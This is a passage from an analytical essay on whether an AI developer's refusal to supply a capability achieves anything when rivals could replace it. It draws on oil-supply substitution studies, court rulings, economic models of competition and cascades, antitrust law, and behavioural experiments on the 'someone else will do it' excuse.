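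Peter Erickson of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who studied US federal leases with Michael Lazarus, estimated that each barrel left undeveloped cuts oil use by about half a barrel, according to DeSmog's *'Keep It In the Ground' Approach to Fossil Fuels on US Public* (2018). In an earlier analysis that also covered coal and gas, the institute estimated that phasing out the leases would avoid fuel use equivalent to more than 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, as summarised in *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits* (Davis, 2016).

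For Norway, which pumps about 2% of the world's oil, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, estimated that other producers would replace 55% of any oil it withheld. Some buyers would also switch to coal or gas, which cancels roughly another 9% of the emissions saved. After a small adjustment for emissions from the drilling itself, the net saving is 35%. The result depends heavily on OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and on the elasticities:

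| Assumption about the oil market | Net emissions saved, as a share of those from the withheld oil |
|---|---|
| OPEC maximises its income (main case) | 35% |
| OPEC acts like any competitive producer | 38% |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 49% |
| OPEC keeps the oil price fixed | 0.5% |
| Supply is twice as elastic as demand | 20% |
| Demand is twice as elastic as supply | 53% |

If OPEC pumps enough oil to hold the price steady, buyers have no reason to cut back, and Norway achieves almost nothing by withholding its own. So a single large rival can make the replaceability objection true if it has enough spare capacity and is determined to replace every lost sale at the old price.

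Fæhn and colleagues found that withholding oil was worthwhile even in their main case, where it saves only about a third of the oil's emissions. Norway's cheapest way to cut global emissions by 5 million tonnes was to make about two-thirds of the cut by pumping less oil. Relying only on lower consumption at home would have more than doubled the cost. Closing some ageing fields would have sacrificed hardly any profit. An AI developer's refusal can likewise be worth making if it sacrifices little, even when rivals replace most of what the developer withholds.

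The agreement among these studies is less independent than it seems, because they use some of the same elasticity estimates. Nobody can check the replacement rate directly, either. As Prest and colleagues point out, if a well in New Mexico closes, nobody can identify which well elsewhere makes up the difference. The evidence against perfect substitution is still strong, because perfect substitution would require buyers or rival producers to behave in ways that hardly anyone has observed in the oil market. The evidence is much weaker on whether the true rate is 45% or 70%.

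### What courts made of perfect substitution

US law requires federal agencies to compare the environmental effects of a project with those of doing nothing. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land, considered four new leases for two Wyoming coal mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. It concluded that refusing the leases would not reduce emissions because other mines would supply the same amount.

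In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reasoning. The bureau had no data showing that other mines could replace 230 million tons of coal a year at a similar price. It acknowledged that the replacement coal would cost more but did not consider whether power companies would then burn less of it. A government forecast the bureau relied on suggested that if coal prices were 52% higher in 2030, the country would use 16% less coal, which implies a demand elasticity of roughly 0.3.

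The judges also called the assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. That objection would have applied even if the bureau had produced more data. But the judges did not estimate how much coal other mines would replace, and they left the leases in force while the bureau redid its analysis.

Wyoming gave the Tenth Circuit a better version of the bureau's argument, that neighbouring mines in the same basin would supply the replacement coal at the same cost. If they could, S would be very high and the bureau would have been nearly right. The court set this argument aside because the bureau had never made it and had instead pointed to mines outside the region. An AI company that invokes a competitor is usually arguing, as Wyoming did, that a similar supplier could provide the same thing at the same cost.

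In the Australian case *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company wanted to open a mine for coking coal, which steelmakers use. Its expert said that steelmakers had few alternatives, so if the mine were refused, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia instead. The judge, in the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, called this argument flawed because there was no certainty that those mines would open, according to Environmental Law Australia. He also noted that American courts had rejected similar reasoning, according to Mondaq. He refused permission for the mine, partly because of its visual impact and its effect on nearby land.

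Certainty is a high standard, and even a likely substitute reduces what a refusal achieves. The expert was probably right that demand for coking coal responds less to price than demand for power-station coal does. This would raise the substitution rate, but that alone does not show that the rate was 100%.

In 2020 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned approval of an offshore oil project in Alaska because the agency had left foreign oil consumption out of its emissions estimate. But in 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews, so challenges like this one may now be harder to win.

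### How AI differs from oil

A developer that withholds a capability from all customers is like a producer that leaves oil in the ground. A developer that refuses one customer is more like an exporter that won't sell to a particular country. The exporter can sell the same barrels elsewhere while a rival diverts its own barrels to that country, so everyone ends up with about as much oil as before. In this case the substitution rate can approach 100% even if the industry cannot expand, so the estimates of around half are a poor guide to refusals aimed at one buyer.

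The replacement rate is also higher because AI models are easy to copy. Once a company has trained one, it can serve another customer with more computing power and no new invention. For tasks that an open-weight model does well enough, S is close to infinite, and one developer's refusal removes almost nothing from the market.

When computing power is scarce, rivals can serve new customers only by dropping others, which limits how far they can replace a capability that a developer withholds from everyone. The shortage is less of an obstacle to a rich customer whom one developer has refused. A rival can drop someone who pays less, and the refusing developer has spare computing power to serve the dropped customer.

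Even when there are only a few suppliers at the frontier, one willing rival with spare capacity is enough to replace a withheld supply. The small number of suppliers matters more when the others also have scruples or are already working at full capacity. If the best remaining model is worse, the buyer in effect faces a higher price, because it needs more staff to check the output or gets less useful work for the same money. This is likely to be common, as customers tend to approach the most suitable supplier first. The Regulatory Review's *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (2021) makes the equivalent point about federal land, which companies want mainly because extracting fuel there is cheap.

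A competitor without security clearance can't supply any part of a classified job at any price, so the substitution rate, S, is zero until approval arrives and may then jump. Switching costs, such as rewriting software and retraining staff, delay the move to a new supplier and may deter smaller customers from moving at all. Once a customer has switched, it has little reason to return if the first developer changes its mind. The substitution rate for AI can therefore be low for months and then rise suddenly. How long this takes has to be judged from actual releases, and a rival's willingness to step in can change in the meantime.

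The share that rivals replace also depends on the buyer. A government that considers a surveillance programme essential may pay almost any price, so its D is close to zero. With D at 0.1 and S at 3, rivals would replace 97% of what a developer withheld. An agency with a fixed budget buys about 1% less when the price rises 1%, so its D is 1. If S is only 0.5, rivals would then replace a third. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a lone refusal does least to stop determined buyers with plenty of money, who may also be able to do the most harm. It does more to stop people who would use the capability only if it were cheap and convenient.

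### What the substitute leaves undone

A rival that takes over a refused contract sets off a chain of replacements. Todd's "Simple Analysis" covers only the first replacement, while his "Sophisticated Analysis" covers the whole chain.

Suppose developer A refuses a contract that would do 100 units of harm, and developer B takes it and does the same harm. To staff it, B abandons a fraud-detection project that would have done 30 units of good. Developer C picks up that project with a weaker team and does 20 units of good, but drops a smaller project worth 5, which nobody resumes. Meanwhile, A's freed engineers build something worth 25.

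The Simple Analysis stops at B and gives a counterfactual effect of zero. Over the whole chain, the world loses 30 and 5 units of good and gains 20 and 25, so A's refusal does 10 units of net good even though it prevents none of the original harm. If A's engineers had sat idle, the refusal would have led to a net loss of 15 units. So if a developer wants its refusal to do some good even when a rival steps in, it needs useful work ready for the people and computing power the refusal frees.

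In practice, nobody can trace such a chain very far. Later steps may matter less if each vacancy goes to someone nearly as good as the last person, but that isn't guaranteed. Todd argues that the consequences tied to a job usually settle which career is ethically better, a claim he calls the Dominance Thesis. He considers moral limits on what a person may do and the bad example a harmful job may set, but argues that the job's consequences often outweigh them. If those consequences include the whole chain, anyone who relies on the thesis needs a great deal of information.

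### Whether competition erodes a supplier's scruples

The analysis so far treats refusal as all or nothing, but a developer can often keep the customer and refuse only some uses. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that, under certain conditions, more intense competition makes no difference to a supplier's ethical choices, although people commonly assume that competition makes limits on use harder to maintain.

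In the model, each supplier chooses a price and a level of ethical behaviour. Some buyers prefer an unscrupulous supplier, as a dictator buying weapons might. Suppliers want profit but also care, to varying degrees, about the social effects of what they sell. Suppose a police force would pay $2 more per query for an AI model without restrictions. A developer can keep its restrictions without losing the customer by charging $2 less. The discount is worthwhile if the developer values the harm avoided at more than $2 per query, however many rivals it has.

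In symbols, the supplier chooses its level of ethical behaviour, a, so that

α × W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Here W is the social benefit per unit sold, α is the weight the supplier gives to it, c is the cost of producing a unit, and φ is the discount that buyers require. The prime marks denote the effect of a small increase in a. The equation does not include the number of competitors or how readily customers switch, because two effects of competition cancel exactly in the model. Stronger competition makes a supplier with scruples lose more customers, but it also lowers profit margins, so each lost customer matters less.

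This result doesn't mean that competitive markets are ethical, because a supplier that gives social effects no weight ignores them however many rivals it has. The result also depends on three assumptions, each of which may fail in AI.

One condition is that prices can move. When a regulator fixes the price, suppliers can compete for unscrupulous buyers only by relaxing their standards, and Dewatripont and Tirole show that competition then erodes ethical behaviour. If buyers prefer ethical suppliers, competition has the opposite effect. A free chatbot is in a similar position to a product with a fixed price, because its maker can't easily offer a discount to users who dislike its refusals. A customer that won't accept the restriction at any price poses a different problem.

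A supplier also has to cover its costs. If the developer in the example earns only $1 per query, it can't afford a $2 discount. As competition for unscrupulous buyers intensifies, suppliers with high standards have to lower them to survive, and under the most intense competition all suppliers behave like the least ethical profit-making firm. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the ethical bottom, and in their model a single profit-making firm can start one by entering a market that previously contained only non-profits. They cite evidence that fits this part of the model from American hospitals, where non-profits facing more competition from profit-making hospitals put more weight on financial results when they paid or replaced their managers.

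The model also assumes that the cost of behaving ethically grows in proportion to sales. But training an AI to decline dangerous requests costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. When new competitors divide the market, each developer spreads that cost over fewer users, so competition could weaken standards even if prices are flexible.

The model also assumes that suppliers care about consequences in proportion to how much they sell, which does not describe someone like Williams's George, who objects to the work itself. For suppliers like him, competition weakens scruples if it increases each remaining firm's sales, because more profit is then at stake. If new firms leave each supplier with fewer sales, less profit is at stake and scruples are easier to keep.

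Ponthière and Stevens (2025), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, reject the favourable reading of the result. They argue that markets transmit people's moral values imperfectly, so suppliers take too few moral actions. For example, a developer's customers often can't see what it has declined to do for others, so they can't reward it for refusing.

Dewatripont and Tirole would rather protect ethical suppliers from the most intense pressure than weaken competition in general. Investors who accept lower returns can provide some of that protection, because they let a developer offer a discount it couldn't otherwise afford. The developer can then keep its limits for as long as those investors are willing to accept lower returns.

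## How a refusal affects rivals and the refuser's influence

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, and each may have its own scruples, whereas market models assume many rival suppliers that respond to price. One company's refusal might therefore be the last one needed to keep the capability from the customer, or it might lead other companies to refuse as well.

### When each supplier decides alone

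Suppose n companies could supply a capability and the customer needs only one of them. Each refuses with probability r, whatever the others do. One company's refusal then stops the customer only if all the other n − 1 companies also refuse, which has probability

r^(n − 1)

A refusal prevents the harm only if every other supplier also refuses. With four suppliers who each independently refuse 80% of the time, the chance that the other three all refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. With six suppliers who each refuse half the time, the chance that the other five all refuse is only 3%. If the harm is 100 units and refusing sacrifices 5 units of good, refusing prevents an expected 51 units of harm in the first market, which makes it clearly worthwhile, but only about 3 units in the second, which makes it slightly counterproductive.

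A competitor with good intentions may still supply a capability that others refuse to supply. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider several agents who all want only the common good, each of whom could take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best, because only one agent has to underestimate the harm. For example, five AI companies might correctly judge a surveillance tool too dangerous to sell, while a sixth sells it after an honest mistake about the danger. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much.

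Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone in such cases. A company about to sell something that five competent rivals have declined to sell should suspect that it has missed a danger. A lone refuser also has some reason to recheck its judgement, although the judgement of rivals with a financial reason to think a use harmless is weak evidence that it is. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that agents are not inherently subject to the curse, and that an agent that allows for its own fallibility can avoid much of it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that the curse's proponents concede that history does not clearly support conformity.

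The formula also assumes that the suppliers' choices are independent, which is unlikely when they all look at the same request. Suppose half of requests are flagrant and half are debatable, and each of six suppliers refuses a flagrant request with probability 0.9 and a debatable one with probability 0.1. The average refusal rate is still 50%, but the chance that the other five all refuse is 59% for a flagrant request and practically zero for a debatable one. A single developer's refusal is therefore most likely to decide whether a request is blocked when almost everybody finds the use repugnant.

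In that example, the developers' refusals don't influence each other. A refusal has a larger effect if it also makes other developers more willing to refuse. If it raises each of five rivals' probability of refusing from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance that all five refuse rises from 3% to 17%.

One company's refusal can be decisive when the customer needs several different inputs. A surveillance system might require a model, a cloud provider and specialised chips. If only one company makes one of those parts, its refusal is enough to block the system, even if the other suppliers are eager to take part.

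### Thresholds and cascades

Some companies would refuse if enough others did. Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of behaviour in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Take six developers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developer with threshold 0 refuses without waiting for anyone. That satisfies the developer with threshold 1, their two refusals satisfy the next, and soon all six have refused. Small changes produce very different results:

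| Thresholds of the six developers | What happens | Number who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Each refusal triggers the next | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | One refuses and nobody follows | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Everyone waits for someone else | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, never | Five refuse and the sixth supplies | 5 |

The first two groups differ by a single step in one company's threshold. The initial refusal prevents all the harm in the first group, because nobody would have refused without it, but prevents none in the second. A failed refusal is therefore poor evidence that the industry was indifferent. A developer deciding whether to refuse first can't see its rivals' thresholds, and the rivals may not know their own until they have to decide.

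Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make such cascades less fragile. If one of the two developers with threshold 2 happened to refuse early, perhaps because of a staff protest, the other would follow and the cascade would run to the end.

Cascades can also run backwards. If all six developers are refusing and the one with threshold 1 starts supplying, the developer with threshold 5 no longer has five others refusing with it, so it starts supplying too. The one with threshold 4 follows, and so on until only the original refuser is left. Export bans on landmines spread from country to country in the 1990s, but governments can write a ban into law, which takes longer to reverse than a company's policy.

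### What a refusal tells other people

Rivals may also follow because a refusal changes what they believe. How much a refusal reveals about a company's motives depends on what else the company gains from it. Suppose a contract would earn $200 million, and the goodwill from turning it down is worth $50 million. A company that doesn't care about the harm takes the contract. A company that would pay $180 million to avoid the harm turns it down, so observers learn something about its motives. If the goodwill were worth $250 million, both companies would refuse and observers would learn nothing. Public approval of refusals therefore makes them more common but less informative.

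Staff may pay more attention to a developer's refusal than anyone else does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible when skilled researchers are scarce.

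Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may tell Anthropic whatever they think it wants to hear. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care. Candidates can easily say they admire a company's refusal, so accepting a lower salary to work there would be better evidence that they care.

Customers can conclude from a refusal that the developer will probably keep its promises to them too, but also that it might one day cut them off. Rivals may learn that the danger is real, but also that a rich customer needs a supplier. If the developer announces that it has built something too dangerous to sell, rivals also learn that it can be built. OpenAI amended its own Pentagon contract after another developer's refusal, but such a change can also reflect pressure from a company's own users and staff.

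Legislators should find a company's warning more credible when the company gives up money, but they may not believe that it has. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. President Trump asked why AI leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them, and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The political writer Dave Karpf was also skeptical, noting that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). In November, Amodei disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay because it gives rivals time to catch up.

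### "I will refuse if you do"

A developer can try to link the choices directly by promising to refuse if its rivals do. Whether that works depends on how much each company cares about the harm. Suppose two developers could take a contract worth 10 units of profit, which they would split if both supplied. Each values preventing the harm at V, and the harm occurs unless both refuse. One developer's payoffs are:

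| | Rival refuses | Rival supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses | V | 0 |
| Developer supplies | 10 | 5 |

If V is 15, each developer wants to refuse as long as the other does. The only obstacle is fear that the other will give in, which the Google and OpenAI employees accused the Pentagon of exploiting. A believable promise is enough to remove that fear. But if each company only promises to follow the other, both could go on supplying, so a better promise is to refuse now and reconsider only if the rival supplies.

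If V is 7, each developer gets 7 units when both refuse and 5 when both supply, so both would rather refuse together. But each can get 10 by supplying while the other refuses, so neither should trust a promise alone. They need a penalty of more than 3 units for breaking the promise, and a way to detect a breach. Breaches are difficult to detect when the work takes place on classified systems.

In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Under Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, partly so that others could verify promises about pace. The plan left limits on the rate of progress to an industry-wide agreement.

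OpenAI said the same day that it would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). So a first move can bring a quick response from a rival, much as safety policies have spread between laboratories. But giving up a large customer is a much bigger sacrifice than admitting evaluators, and a company that matches a rival's commitment on evaluators may not follow it in refusing a customer.

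### When a refusal makes things worse

Persuading a rival to refuse can increase harm if a more reckless one still supplies the capability. Suppose a careful developer would do 80 units of harm by supplying it, a second would do 100 and a reckless third would do 130, and the customer prefers them in that order. If only the careful developer refuses, the harm rises from 80 to 100. If the second follows its example, the harm rises to 130. The harm falls to zero only if the third refuses too. Leaving aside any delay and any moral reasons for not taking part, a careful developer that expects the second to follow should therefore refuse only if the chance that the third will also refuse is above 38%.

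Refusals can also strengthen the least scrupulous supplier over time. It collects the revenue its rivals turn down, spends it on research and computing power, and may later be the strongest bidder for contracts that those rivals would have handled more carefully.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a related danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity, or how much the team hates losing.

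When the teams know each other's capabilities, the threat of being overtaken limits how much safety the leader can choose. Suppose it leads the runner-up by L and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − L, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − L. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). Overtaking is better for the runner-up whenever s is greater than L / e, so L / e is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up an incentive to overtake.

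Now suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, with e at 0.5. The leader is 0.3 ahead and can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If the leader drops out on principle, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk doubles to 80%. If the second team drops out instead, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 20%. In this model, more teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, but a withdrawal can help or hurt depending on who withdraws.

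These numbers apply to a developer that leaves a winner-takes-all race, which is a much bigger step than declining one contract. The model also gives every team the same motives, so it can't show what happens when a scrupulous team leaves the race to unscrupulous ones. It does explain why a leading developer might accept many limits on its products but be reluctant to stop building them.

Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that this is a bad bargain if the safety practices are inadequate. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can still set an example from second place.

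### Leaving or staying

A developer that refuses may lose its say in how the customer uses AI. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed the choice between exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation or no longer buying from it, and voice means trying to change it by complaining or arguing. Exit can weaken voice. For example, the customers most likely to demand improvements from Nigeria's state railway left when they could ship by lorry instead. Losing them did not force the railway to improve, because it could rely on public money.

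Staying has its own risks. Hirschman discusses officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were expected and could therefore be discounted. As the policy got worse, these officials could more easily tell themselves that they were needed to prevent something even worse. An AI company inside a military programme could easily reason the same way.

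Hirschman also thought that voice works better when the speaker could plausibly leave. This is a problem for anyone who tells a developer both that it is replaceable and that it should stay to exert influence. A customer that can quickly switch to an equal competitor has little reason to listen to the developer. Both claims can be true only if the influence comes from something other than bargaining power, such as engineers' everyday choices about safeguards, or if the customer wants advice.

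Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare the two strategies for shareholders in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Suppose a company could spend $100 million of its profits to spare other people $150 million of harm. If a shareholder with a millionth of the shares casts the deciding vote for the change, she loses $100 and everyone else together gains about $50 million. She should vote for it if she gives other people's welfare more than about two-millionths of the weight she gives her own. Voice can therefore succeed if a majority of shareholders care even mildly about others.

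A concerned shareholder achieves much less by selling her shares than by voting, because investors who don't care about the harm buy them at a small discount. Selling achieves the best outcome only if everyone cares a great deal. But if most shareholders are purely selfish, the concerned ones lose every vote, and selling becomes more effective because it at least lowers the value of a harmful company.

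A supplier rarely has a vote in officials' decisions, but it may be able to argue its case, so it should ask whether those officials are open to persuasion. Staying is more promising if they share some of its concerns and have agreed to enforceable limits. If they have already rejected those limits, or the supplier can't see how they use its product, leaving will usually accomplish more.

In the worked example, where the substitute is 90% as harmful and arrives after seven months, refusing averts 102.5 of 500 units of harm over five years. To do better by staying, the developer would have to use its influence to cut the harm by more than 20.5% over the five years, or by more than 62.5% if only the first year is counted. If an equally harmful substitute were available at once, any reduction in harm would be enough. Staying is therefore most attractive when the customer can replace the developer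 quickly, but that is also when the customer has the least reason to give the developer a say.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to refuse

US antitrust law is an obstacle for competitors that want to refuse together. It generally lets a company choose its own customers, but section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A rival that sees a refusal and independently decides to follow is usually safe, since similar behaviour is not by itself an agreement. If one company offers to refuse on the condition that another does too, and the other accepts, that looks much more like an agreement, so the promises that would link suppliers' choices most reliably also carry the most legal risk.

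On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' favourable replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

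The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" as a substitute for "individual accountability", and say it makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, as Huamani reported. A joint refusal to support one kind of surveillance would raise a narrower issue, since ordinary subscribers would lose little and the complaint would come from the customer that wanted the surveillance.

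Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against a boycott by lawyers who refused to represent poor defendants until their fees rose. It distinguished that case from a civil rights boycott of shops that it had protected in 1982, partly because the lawyers stood to gain financially. AI developers who jointly gave up revenue would have a better argument than the lawyers did, but unlike the civil rights boycotters, they compete with each other.

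Amodei's request for a waiver met strong resistance. Earlier in 2026, senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate in this way. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

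The antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. Several suggested that the Justice Department could review particular proposals in advance. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate implies (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

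Companies may still refuse individually and ask for a law that binds everyone, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. A law could impose a penalty, which a promise alone lacks. It could also stop a domestic supplier that would never have refused voluntarily, although it might not reach a foreign one.

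## Experiments on the excuse that someone else will do it

How rivals respond to a refusal depends partly on whether they think refusing is pointless. Economists have studied this belief by offering people real money to do something harmful and varying whether someone else could do it instead. When people use the replaceability objection to justify acting selfishly, economists call it the replacement excuse.

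### Social norms

*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experiments in which participants could take a selfish action. In some situations, another participant could take the action if the first one declined. If the excuse influences people, they should be more selfish when someone else could take the action instead.

The 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* reported that people used the excuse only when no social norm classed the action as immoral. In *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, a summary of a talk on the project, Bartling (2015) suggested that a clear norm makes people focus on their own conduct, as George does in Williams's example. Without one, they seem to care about the outcome, which they can't change if someone else will act anyway.

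The 2023 version makes a weaker claim, that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. If the stronger claim were true, a developer could weaken the excuse among its rivals by helping to establish that a use is wrong, even if it couldn't change what they expect each other to do. That remains a reasonable hypothesis, but it is less promising for uses that people still disagree about, such as some military applications of AI.

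### One taker in a group of eight

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, €10 to let a mouse die. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. The animals were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have died, and the researchers kept alive those that participants saved. Participants learned this only afterwards.

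Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the €10. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices. Each could take €10, but if even one person did, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 59% of people took the money, and all the mice died in every group.

Falk and colleagues expected most people to weight the harm by their chance of being pivotal, much as in the test p × H > c. For example, someone who would give up €40 to save eight mice should refuse €10 only if the chance that the other seven will all refuse is above 25%. Participants behaved roughly like this, in that the less likely they thought they were to be pivotal, the more often they took the money.

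The loss of the mice in every group exaggerates the effect of the excuse. One taker was enough for a group to lose its mice, and even if people in groups had refused as often as those who decided alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been below 1%. The excuse can explain only the rise in takers from 46% to 59%, or about one person in eight, and that difference was only narrowly significant by the usual statistical test.

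Falk and colleagues found a larger effect when they repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for the participant and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. About 40% of people took the money when they decided alone, compared with 58% in groups of eight. No group saved its donation. When the groups learned this and chose again, 71% of their members took the money. Choosing again made almost no difference among people who decided alone.

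Almost everyone in the groups overestimated their influence. Given how many people refused, the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2%. Outside observers paid for accurate predictions overestimated that chance by about as much, so the participants were probably not just deceiving themselves. Some people seem to have refused because they wrongly thought their choice might decide the outcome, and experience made them less willing to refuse.

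In a third version, 240 people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices in their group. About a third took the money when everyone before them had refused, but 95% did once someone had destroyed the donation. Of the 30 people who went first, 17 refused, but the donation survived in only two of their groups. When the groups played again, the share of first movers who took the money rose from 43% to 77%. An early refusal is therefore unlikely to hold when many others can still undo it, although the odds are better for a developer with two or three capable rivals than for someone followed by seven strangers.

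In both the mouse and the charity experiments, about 18% of the participants who said their choice had zero chance of changing the outcome still turned down the money. The charity figure is rough because it represents only three people out of 17, and a few participants may have misunderstood the rules.

### Markets where anyone can fill the gap

An open market can produce a harmful outcome in two ways. A few unscrupulous traders may take all the business that others turn down, which economists call market selection. Or people with scruples may start trading too, because they think someone else would do it anyway. Restraining the worst traders could help if selection is the cause, but would achieve much less if everyone is using the excuse.

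Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tried to separate these causes. They placed people in Amsterdam in markets of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade earned money for the buyer and seller but cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The profit shrank as trading went on. The buyer and seller in the first trade had €3.80 to share, but those in the last trades had only €0.20. Each version of the market had 100 participants:

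| Most trades each person could make | Share of possible trades completed | Share of people who tried to make the €0.20 trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15 (the whole market) | 99% | 83% |

In the first two markets, nobody else could take the place of a person who abstained, because everyone had a trading limit. In the third, any other trader on the same side could, and nearly every possible trade went ahead.

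The number of trades doesn't show why people traded, because one eager buyer and one eager seller could have made all 15 by themselves. But the last column suggests that the excuse influenced people. Most people in the unlimited market tried to make the worst trades, including 72% of those who had earlier placed an above-median value on the donation. When the same participants decided individually, only 9% were willing to cancel a donation for €0.20.

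Ziegler and colleagues tested selection more directly by forming markets of people who all valued the donation about as much as the typical participant did, and they told the traders this. An unusually selfish trader therefore had little chance to dominate, but these groups still completed 99.8% of possible trades.

In another test, the researchers changed what participants believed about each other. Before the 13th trade, they showed some participants an earlier session in which 8.5 people on average had tried to make that trade, and others a session in which nobody had. The first group expected about seven other people to be active, and the second expected between three and four. Among those who moved first, 70% of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44% of the second.

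So the forecast that someone else will do it can be partly self-fulfilling. If every developer expects its rivals to supply a capability, each has an excuse to supply it, and the forecast comes true even if most would have preferred to refuse. Other companies would then be ready to replace a developer that refused, but some of them would be supplying the capability only because they also expected their rivals to.

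Ziegler and colleagues relied on participants' estimates of how many others would trade. They also asked participants how likely they were to be pivotal, but the two answers were unrelated, perhaps because the second question was too hard. The link between belief and behaviour did not fully hold with the second measure. The test with earlier sessions is more convincing because the researchers changed the information themselves.

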